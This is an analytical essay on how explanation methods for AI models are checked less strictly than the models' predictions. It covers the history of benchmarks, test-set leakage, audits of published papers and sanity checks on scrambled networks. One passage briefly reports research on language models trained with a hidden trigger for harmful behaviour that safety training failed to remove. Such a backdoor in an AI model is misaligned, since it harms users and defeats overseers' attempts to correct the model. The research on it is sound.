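# Why methods for explaining AI models are validated less strictly than the models they explain

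## How predictions are checked, and what checking an explanation would take

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The fitted program, or model, may sort photographs, score loan applications or write text. Most models today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of numerical weights, and a person who reads those weights learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer. Two largely separate research fields try to explain these answers. Explainable AI (XAI) builds explanations of model decisions for people. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a neural network from its weights and from the numbers it produces while it runs. An explanation method is any procedure from either field that produces an account of why a trained model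 behaves as it does.

Researchers have complained for years that explanation methods are accepted on weaker evidence than the models they explain. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluations of interpretability rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still described interpretability methods as "often validated through intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". The complaint is about validation norms, the evidence a research community expects before it accepts a claim or a method. Judging it requires knowing how the norm for predictions works, how often that norm fails, and what an equivalent for explanations would look like.

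### The photographs and the heat map

Suppose a classifier labels photographs by the animal in them. Its builders test it on 1,000 photographs that were not used in training, each with a label that people agreed on, and it gets 910 right, for a measured accuracy of 91%. By a standard formula, the standard error is the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, and roughly doubling that gives a 95% margin of 1.8 points either way. Nobody needs to understand the classifier to run this test, and a rival who doubts the result can repeat it in minutes.

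Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and an explanation method produces a heat map that marks the ears and muzzle as most important. We can check the prediction against the photograph's label, but we can't check the heat map this way because the label doesn't include a record of which pixels the network relied on. The map looks right because a person would have looked at the ears, but the network may have relied on something else, such as the leash. In that case the map would be wrong despite being convincing, and we might mistake a correct map that highlighted the leash for a bug.

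Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, follow the statistician Leo Breiman in describing a similar split within statistics. In prediction, researchers compare a guess Ŷ with an outcome Y that was held back, while in inference they estimate a quantity β, such as the effect of a drug, that exists independently of the statistical model and that nobody observes directly. An explanation is more like an estimate of β. The analogy is imperfect because researchers explaining a neural network can read every weight and rerun the network as often as they like with parts altered, whereas economists cannot rerun a famine with the harvest changed. All the facts about the network's computation are available, but the field has no agreed rule for deciding which short summary of them should count as the reason.

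### What explanation methods produce

Four kinds of method come up again and again, and their outputs differ enough that one test could hardly serve them all.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. The scores can be displayed as a saliency map over an image, like the one above, or as shading over the words of a sentence. One common version computes how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Barez and colleagues point out that even a correct map of this kind shows only which inputs were influential, not what the network did with them.

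A probe is a small classifier, often a plain logistic regression, that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. The property might be a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. Researchers check the probe by measuring its accuracy on labelled sentences held back from training. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present and decodable, but it does not test whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe a case where this distinction matters. Researchers had trained language models with a hidden trigger that switched on harmful behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates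 two classes, but this did not show anyone how to remove the behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. For each input, it gives the active features and their strengths. A person or a language model then names each feature, such as "legal language", after looking at inputs that activate it. The SAE's training score measures how well it rebuilds the activations, but doesn't check the names. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role in the model.

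A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers present the circuit as a diagram of components and connections, and usually support it by switching components off or swapping their activations and observing how the behaviour changes. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a diagram that looks right, but they leave it unclear whether the diagram contains everything that matters, or whether a different diagram would have passed the same tests.

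### Faithful, convincing, useful

When someone offers an explanation of a model, it is often unclear which of three things they are claiming. They may mean that it is faithful, so it matches what the model actually computes. They may mean that people understand it or find it convincing, which researchers call plausibility. Or they may mean that it is useful, for example because a doctor who sees it catches more of the model's mistakes. An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. A complete printout of a network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful but helps no one. The map with red ears was plausible but, in the leash case, false. An explanation can also be both faithful and clear without changing the doctor's decisions.

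Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, from most to least expensive, and most later discussion uses their terms. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors make diagnoses, the experimenter evaluates those diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method against explanations that other people wrote for the same task. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that ordinary volunteers can do it. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed proxy instead of human participants, such as how few rules a model contains.

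The human-grounded experiments they list measure different things. In a forced choice, volunteers see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures only plausibility. In forward simulation, volunteers see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, including when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Simulation is a much more demanding test because volunteers' answers can be checked against the model's real output, so an explanation that merely sounds good should not help much. But success shows only that the explanation carried information about what the model outputs. Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, so even a volunteer who simulates one of them perfectly may have the wrong idea of how it works.

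None of the three levels directly tested faithfulness, but the term "functionally-grounded" has since come to include it. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for evaluations that measure a proxy for explanation quality in general, and they wanted researchers to use a proxy mainly after experiments with people had validated it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses the same term for checks on "how well the explanation reflects the model", which is faithfulness. A paper that reports a functionally-grounded evaluation may therefore have counted the branches of a decision tree or tested whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. The survey also notes that a faithfulness measure can be very hard to devise for feature attribution, and that researchers in its field rarely run application-grounded tests because these take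 a long time and each application needs its own.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. People don't ask for explanations of a postal-code sorter, because its errors do little harm and the problem is well studied. They ask when they cannot list every way a car might fail, or cannot turn their idea of fairness into a formula. On this view, the demand for explanations is greatest where a complete test is impossible, which partly excuses the weaker validation. The excuse seems to apply more to testing whether explanations are useful than to testing whether they are faithful. Without a complete definition of fair lending, it is hard to score whether an explanation helped an auditor, but whether the network relied on the applicant's postcode does not depend on that definition.

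### How prediction acquired a referee

Machine learning did not always have strict tests of its own. The arrangement it settled on goes by the name of the common task framework, and it works like this:

1. An organiser fixes a task, such as turning recorded speech into text, and a metric that reduces performance on it to a number.
2. The organiser publishes a training set of inputs with their correct answers. Competitors may do whatever they like with it.
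3. The organiser keeps back a test set, drawn in the same way, whose answers the competitors do not see.
4. Competitors submit their models or their predictions, and a referee who has no stake in the result computes the score.
5. The scores go up on a public ranking, and the next round of competitors tries to beat the leader.

Scoring a model's predictions doesn't require knowing how the model works. The test is therefore easy to run, and researchers can agree on whose model predicts best without first agreeing on theory.

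The arrangement has its roots in automatic handwriting recognition. In March 1959 (the date given in *Document Systems Analysis*, Nagy 2010), W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky of Bell Labs presented their work at a computer conference in San Francisco. They had built a scanner that turned handwritten characters into punch cards, and *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang 2024) reports that they had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, for 1,800 characters in all. Several laboratories had already published recognition methods, but each had tested its method only on its own samples. A method by Bledsoe and Browning with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on Highleyman's characters. The two results come from different handwriting, so the drop does not prove that the published figure was false, but it does show that others could learn little from that figure about how the method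 would perform on other samples. Other laboratories asked for the cards, and Highleyman offered to mail them to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping, though he warned that a proper standard should be more complete.

Orr and Kang credit Bledsoe with what was probably the first documented split into training and test data, with 40 writers for training and 10 for testing. Highleyman's recollection, from more than half a century later, suggests that the idea was already around. He describes fitting an earlier recogniser on half of his samples and testing it on the other half (Highleyman, 2017). It identified 73% correctly, and Bell Labs ended the project.

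The habit became a norm because funding came to depend on it. American funders had lost faith in AI research during the 1970s after a run of extravagant promises. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, got speech recognition funded again by tying it to fixed tasks and numerical scores, with the government's standards institute, NIST, as the neutral referee. According to Orr and Kang, the researchers disliked this and compared it to being back in first grade. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church as saying that the programme worked anyway because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and that people who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. An early product was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers,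 already divided into training and test portions.

The practice then spread without any agency behind it. In 1987 a doctoral student, David Aha, opened a public archive of datasets, which researchers adopted because it let them compare results. Yann LeCun kept an informal ranking on a personal website for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In February 1999 the error rates listed there ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a neural network. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement on its recommendation system. It held back about three million ratings, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so that nobody could win by tuning a model to the leaderboard.

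### How predictive tests go wrong

The predictive norm is less reliable in practice than this history suggests. The most common failure is leakage, in which information about the answers gets into training. A model that predicts high blood pressure will score well if one of its inputs is whether the patient takes blood-pressure drugs, but it will be useless for patients who haven't been diagnosed. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reports of such errors affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than traditional logistic regression. A published held-out score therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers were really held out. Researchers have criticized benchmarks for many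 other reasons too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) collects about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus on problems with AI benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

A test set may also become less reliable with repeated use. Textbooks advise leaving it untouched until the end, but popular test sets have gone through tens of thousands of evaluations, and a community that keeps whatever scores well might slowly fit its models to the quirks of one set of images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested this by building new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran a large collection of older and newer models on the new sets. On the new ImageNet images, the models did about 11 to 14% worse (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026,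 *The Benchmarking Epistemology*), a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images differed subtly from the old ones, despite all their care. If researchers had been fitting models to the old test images, the newest models would probably have lost the most accuracy, since their designers had had the longest time to learn from earlier scores. But the drop was smaller for the newer, more accurate models, and the ranking of models hardly changed. *Datasets* argues that this result favours shared test sets. If carefully repeating the same collection procedure can change accuracy by as much as five years of progress, researchers who each gathered their own data could never compare results.

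Language models trained on much of the public internet are harder to test, because the test may be in their training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes tests that it cannot see. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before the set was released in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for it. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and in 18.8% the tests checked for things that were not requested in the report.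 The company also tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some of the problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because they looked troublesome. It comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% or so of the benchmark's 500 problems are defective. That share is large compared with the recent progress of the best models, which had gained six points in half a year to reach 80.9%, and it is about the size of the remaining gap to 100%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

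### What a score entitles anyone to conclude

In each of these cases somebody computed the number correctly and other people read too much into it. Psychologists met the same problem with intelligence tests, and they developed validity theory to deal with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka carry the theory over to benchmarks. Their starting point is the average error on the n test examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

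where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ a penalty for the difference. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the animal classifier has R̂ = 0.09. The quantity of real interest is the expected error R(f), the average over all the examples that the same source could ever produce. Three conditions together are enough to justify reading the one as an estimate of the other: the test data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Leakage breaks the independence of model and test. The margin of 1.8 points above holds only if all three are met.

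Anything beyond that needs further assumptions, in the form M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M together with assumptions A yields an inference I. Generalizing from one benchmark to others assumes that performance is stable across datasets. For ImageNet, the evidence supports this for the ranking of models but not for their error rates. Generalizing from benchmarks to "image classification" assumes that the task, the images and the metric capture what people mean by that term. This assumption has known weaknesses for ImageNet, where around 20% of the images could plausibly carry more than one label but the answer key allows only one. Basing a decision on a score requires assumptions about costs and purposes. Netflix paid its million-dollar prize but never used the winning system, a combination of 104 algorithms. The system was too cumbersome for the gain in accuracy, and the company had moved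 into streaming, where it could watch what customers did and had less use for predicted ratings.

Low scores need to be interpreted with the same care. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, participants submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that these scores show lives to be unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey contained the relevant facts.

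Suppose someone scores heat maps by covering the red region with a grey patch and recording how far the classifier's confidence in "dog" falls. This is easy to measure, but to conclude that the classifier relied on the ears, one has to assume that it treats a dog with a grey patch on its head as it treats ordinary photographs, although it has never seen such an image. Its confidence might have fallen because of the patch itself. When checking predictions, the first inference is from a sample to the population it came from, and the quantity is the same in both. Checking an explanation requires first inferring from a number to a concept, "relied on", whose meaning is disputed, and a larger sample does not help resolve that dispute.

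Predictions never met a perfect standard, so it would be unfair to hold explanation methods to one. A better standard is whether a claim can publicly fail a shared test that is easy to run. Predictive benchmarks mostly provide such tests, and the embarrassing episodes are part of the evidence. Highleyman could show that the 78.4% result did not hold more widely because he had a common set of characters to test it on. Recht and colleagues could check whether repeated use had made ImageNet's test set unreliable because the procedure for building it was public, and OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty problems because anyone can read them. No agency has imposed anything similar on explanations, and benchmarks for them arrived late. The answer can also differ between claims about the same method. Any laboratory can reuse the same held-out sentences to show within an hour that a probe cannot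 find sentiment in a model's activations, but there is no such routine test of whether the model uses what a probe has found.

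## Surveys and audits of published papers

If researchers accept explanation methods on weak evidence, their papers should show it. Several groups have reviewed hundreds or thousands of papers and counted how often authors tested the explanations they presented. The rates range from under 1% to more than half, in large part because the groups searched different collections of papers, and some counted only tests with people while others accepted any experiment.

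### Papers that introduce a method

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, perhaps hand-picked, in which the explanation looks reasonable. One in five included a user study.

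Anecdotes are weak evidence even when they aren't cherry-picked, because a heat map can look right and still be wrong, as in the leash example. But the count also means that about two thirds of the papers went beyond examples, which is better than the usual complaint suggests. Not all of those papers tested whether the explanations were true. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that an evaluation might cover, and only some, such as correctness, concern faithfulness. Measuring how compact an explanation is, for example, doesn't test whether it is true. The low share of user studies, one in five, isn't always a fault either. Some critics cited by Nauta and colleagues object that users favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, so a method that is faithful to a strange model can score badly in a user study. The low share is mainly a problem for authors who claim that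 their explanations help people.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Position*. They want explainability researchers to put more effort into goals and definitions and less into ad hoc new methods. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

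The coding is the weak point here. The researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions provide almost no information about accuracy on any single question. A 12% error rate would also be larger than the share of papers in which the model reported user studies, so wrong "yes" answers at that rate could account for all of them. The model probably did better than that on this question, since it is easy to tell whether a paper includes a user study. Deciding whether a paper contains a test of faithfulness takes more judgment, and the model recorded only whether the authors claimed one. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves point out that the common faithfulness tests measure different things, and that one method can pass some and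 fail others.

The two surveys covered different sets of papers, so their figures of 20% and 11% don't show that user studies became less common. Nauta and colleagues calculated their figure from papers that introduced new methods, drawn from twelve conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues included all kinds of papers on explanation, but from only three conferences. They also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, which they did not include.

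### How 0.7% and 54% come from the same papers

The lowest figure is the work of Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With the help of a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and narrowed the results in steps:

1. A search for "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" and similar terms returned 18,254 papers.
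2. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation.
3. The researchers read the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. In 128 of the 237, the authors had tested the explanations with people. In the other 109 they had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, and dividing it by 237 gives 54%, but neither percentage is a good estimate of how often XAI researchers test their explanations on people.

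The 0.7% is too low because the search in step 2 covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human", "user" or a close variant just before one of a few words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract whose only such phrase is "user study" does not match. A paper that describes its experiment only in the body does not match either. Nobody read the remaining 18,001 papers, and the 0.7% counts them all as lacking a test with people.

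Suh and colleagues reply that even if their criteria were off by a factor of ten, the true rate would be only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found user studies in about 20% of their papers and Moshkovitz and colleagues in 11%, so the true rate is probably higher than that, at least for the large conferences. Some of the 18,254 papers also hardly need a test with users, such as those on models built to discover scientific principles that experts can check directly. Suh and colleagues think such papers are a small minority, but leaving them out would raise the percentage further.

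The 54% has the opposite problem, because it describes papers whose abstracts already mention something like human evaluation, and these are the most likely to contain one. The other 46% includes papers that never promised to test their explanations on anyone, because the search also picked up papers that used human feedback or human labels to build a system.

The 128 papers counted as successes vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for doctors or pilots. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that amounted to asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures plausibility at best. The count of 128 therefore includes some studies that provide little evidence, and it also misses many studies with people.

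### Ready-made explanations

In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed papers that applied AI to a practical problem and called the result explainable. They searched for papers from 2016 to 2022 that referred to SHAP or LIME, two popular feature-attribution tools that anyone can download and run. They began with 487 papers and kept 187, after dropping those that were not freely available, did not describe an application or did not use an explanation method.

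Of the 187 papers, 152 (81%) did not evaluate their explanations in any way. Evaluation was more common among papers that proposed a new explanation method (16 of 49, or 33%) than among those that used the SHAP library (10 of 102, or 10%).

Mainali and Weber counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations, including a case study, so a stricter definition would have produced an even lower rate. Only one of them read the papers, and in their table they describe the group of 16 as papers with new explanation methods, but in their text as papers with new evaluation methods. The gap between 33% and 10% is probably not due to sampling chance, but I put less weight on it than on the overall 81%.

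Mainali and Weber argue that the quality of feature attributions varies a great deal between applications, so SHAP's success in one is a poor guide to how well it will work in another. This counters the defense that SHAP users don't need to test an established method again before each use. Their view fits normal practice in prediction, where a hospital that trains a standard algorithm on its own records would still measure its accuracy on held-out patients, however well the algorithm had worked in other hospitals.

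Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and their answers suggest why this test is often skipped. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Eight had assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Still, 26 of the 34 reported that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

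### The age of a 5% figure

A survey by Adadi and Berrada (2018) found that only 5% of 381 XAI papers focused explicitly on evaluation. Lopes, Silva and colleagues (2022) repeated the figure in *XAI Systems Evaluation*, and Stefanowski (2026) took it from them for *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*. The 5% includes only papers that were mainly about evaluation, so a paper that introduced a method and tested it thoroughly would fall into the other 95%.

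Stefanowski cites a second figure from the same source but overstates it. In a review of work on explainable robots and software agents, nearly all the authors claimed that explanations serve users. Stefanowski writes that most of them had not tested this with a user study, but Lopes and colleagues give the share as 41% of 62 papers.

### Counting causal claims in mechanistic interpretability

Fewer counts exist for mechanistic interpretability. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments, but they don't count how many fall short. Two other groups have done counts, and both examined causal claims.

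Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, asked whether authors state the assumptions that their causal claims need. Suppose researchers swap the activations of a few components and the model completes a sentence with a different name. To conclude that these components are *the* circuit for choosing names, they must assume, among other things, that the swap did not activate another pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu call this an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the result to support one causal claim over its rivals.

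They coded ten papers on four questions, using the main texts as well as the abstracts. Two people then independently coded thirty papers on the same questions.

| Question | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty papers, two coders: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is in the abstract? | 2 explicitly causal, 8 implicitly causal, none with a stated basis | 80% | 0.56 |
| Are the identification assumptions in the main text? | 0 in a section of their own, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
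| Is there a test that could have refuted the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

The last question is whether a paper presents a result as proof of a cause when another explanation might fit equally well. For example, a circuit may reproduce most of a model's behaviour, but a different circuit might have scored just as well. Only two papers avoided this mistake, and both were critiques of existing methods.

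Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately to cover four lines of research, and they say that the results do not estimate how common the problem is. Even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If a quarter of all papers in the field had a section on identification assumptions, about one in eighteen such samples would include no paper with one.

The extension to thirty papers has a more serious problem, which is that the coders saw only titles, abstracts and a few details such as the venue and year. On whether authors disclose their assumptions, they agreed about 17 of the 30 papers. Kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

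κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two coders would reach by chance, given how often each of them used each label. An observed agreement of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.26 imply a chance agreement of about 0.42, so the coders did only modestly better than chance. When another coder went through the thirty papers again, kappa against the earlier settled codes was 0.08, or almost nothing. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coding rule was unclear, or that the coders were looking for something that abstracts seldom contain.

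Lin and Liu still treat as solid their finding that none of the thirty papers has a section devoted to identification assumptions, but abstracts cannot establish this. An author could write three pages on assumptions without mentioning them in the abstract. Two people who read the same abstract will agree that they see no such section whether or not the paper has one, so their agreement is not evidence that the section is missing. Abstracts can show how authors present their claims to a reader in a hurry. On this point, the coders' labels imply that authors let a validation score take the place of assumptions in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

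Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. *Position* (2026) compares the strength of papers' claims with the strength of their methods, ranking both on a three-rung ladder. The lowest rung is association, as when a probe can read sentiment from a model's activations. The second is intervention, as when changing the activations changes the output. The highest is for claims about what would have happened on a particular input, and the researchers also placed words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" there. A language model applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 claims it could score (53.5%).

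That figure depends on the coding rule. It falls to 47% if the researchers excuse wording that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit" for "the circuit we found". When they ran the same language model again through an automated procedure, they got 42%. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading any of these numbers as a share of unreliable findings, and cite a paper with strongly worded claims whose results several groups later replicated. Their audit is evidence about what authors in this field feel free to write, which is part of a validation norm, but it does not measure how often those authors are wrong.

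The two audits also differ on one well-known paper, which describes a circuit for choosing names in the language model GPT-2 Small. Lin and Liu write that the paper never addresses the concern about parallel pathways, while Joshi and colleagues cite it as evidence that other pathways can be enough to produce a behaviour.

### A disclosure rule borrowed from economics

Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

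1. state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

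The model for this is econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates effects from data. If an economist claims that a training programme raised wages, readers expect an explanation of why the people who enrolled would not have earned more anyway, given everything known about them, and why training one person did not change another's wages. Neither assumption can be verified from the wage data alone. Lin and Liu concede that this custom has not ended disputes about causes in economics, but they argue that it lets critics know which assumptions to attack.

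Lin and Liu expect three objections to their disclosure rule. The first is that mechanistic interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Authors could avoid the rule by rewording their claims, but a paper that claims only an association when it has shown only an association is already an improvement. The second objection is that formal rules are premature. Lin and Liu answer that the interventions already depend on these assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down. The third is that the new sections could become boilerplate. They admit this and want reviewers to check for substance, but their offer of templates that authors can copy may make the problem worse. The larger gap in their case is that they give no evidence that disclosure made economists' results more reliable. The rule would make weak claims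 easier to find, which seems worth having, but somebody would still need to run the tests.

### The missing comparison

All these counts concern explanations. Nauta and colleagues write that predictive models have standard metrics and explanations do not, and Moshkovitz and colleagues write that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, which XAI lacks. Neither group coded a sample of papers on predictive models to check, nor did any of the other surveys and audits. Kapoor and Narayanan list 294 papers affected by leakage, but they gathered known failures rather than sampling a literature, so their list doesn't show how common failure is.

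Papers on predictive models very likely do better than papers on explanation methods on the crudest question, which is whether they report a score at all. It would be astonishing if a third of the papers that introduce a classifier at a leading conference offered only a few well-chosen examples. The gap might be much smaller on stricter questions. I suspect few papers on predictive models devote a numbered section to the assumptions under which their test score would carry over to real use, so many would also fail Lin and Liu's standard.

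The 187 papers that Mainali and Weber collected would allow an unusually close comparison, because in each one the same authors present both a predictive model and an explanation of it. Mainali and Weber recorded whether the authors tested the explanation at all, but not whether they tested the model on held-out data. Until someone records both, the difference in norms is an inference from how the two kinds of research are usually done, and its size is unknown.

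## Tests on random and scrambled models

Nobody knows what the correct heat map for the dog would look like, but anyone can build a network that has learned nothing about dogs by replacing every weight in the classifier with a random number. If an explanation method still marks the ears and muzzle on this scrambled network, the original heat map was not evidence that the trained network had learned to rely on them. The scrambled network is a null model, a version of the system known to lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for.

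The same reasoning applies to medical tests. If a pregnancy test comes out positive for everyone, the result is correct for those who are pregnant, but they learn nothing from it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known cautionary tale from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. This happened because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Testing 1,000 unrelated spots at the usual 5% threshold will produce about 50 positive results by chance. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, by replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the random model's activations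 correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A routine statistical correction should remove these weak correlations, but it does not help when a scrambled model produces strong results.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Some saliency methods produce output that looks very much like that of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that outlines the objects in a picture without using any trained model. Starting from this resemblance, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to find out which methods depend on the network at all.

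In the first test, they scrambled the network's weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and computing a new saliency map after each step, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

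| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the output would respond to a small change in the pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Fails |
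| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | A similar product, with the gradient averaged along a path from a blank image | Mixed |

Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how they compared the maps. After scrambling, both methods still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph, but the signs, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, had become random. The rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately if they kept the signs, but stayed high if they ignored the signs. A linear model helps explain why the outline survives. If the output is Σ wᵢxᵢ, then gradient × input gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ, which is zero wherever the pixel is black, whatever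 the weights. A white digit on a black background therefore produces a digit-shaped map even with random weights.

Networks trained on shuffled labels allow an unusually direct comparison between the two validation norms. They did no better than guessing on new images, so an ordinary held-out test immediately reveals their failure. The failure is not evident from their saliency maps, where guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as favourable evidence. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could also mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

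### Two replies

Guided backpropagation may have failed because of the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit, as a trained one should. If the correct map is the same for both networks, producing the same map for both is not evidence against the method.

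In their terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher examines. They therefore compare maps over every task t that could have produced an image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ a network trained on task t and M′ a random network. A method that ignores the model gives a difference of zero on every task, so one task with a clear difference is enough to clear it of that charge.

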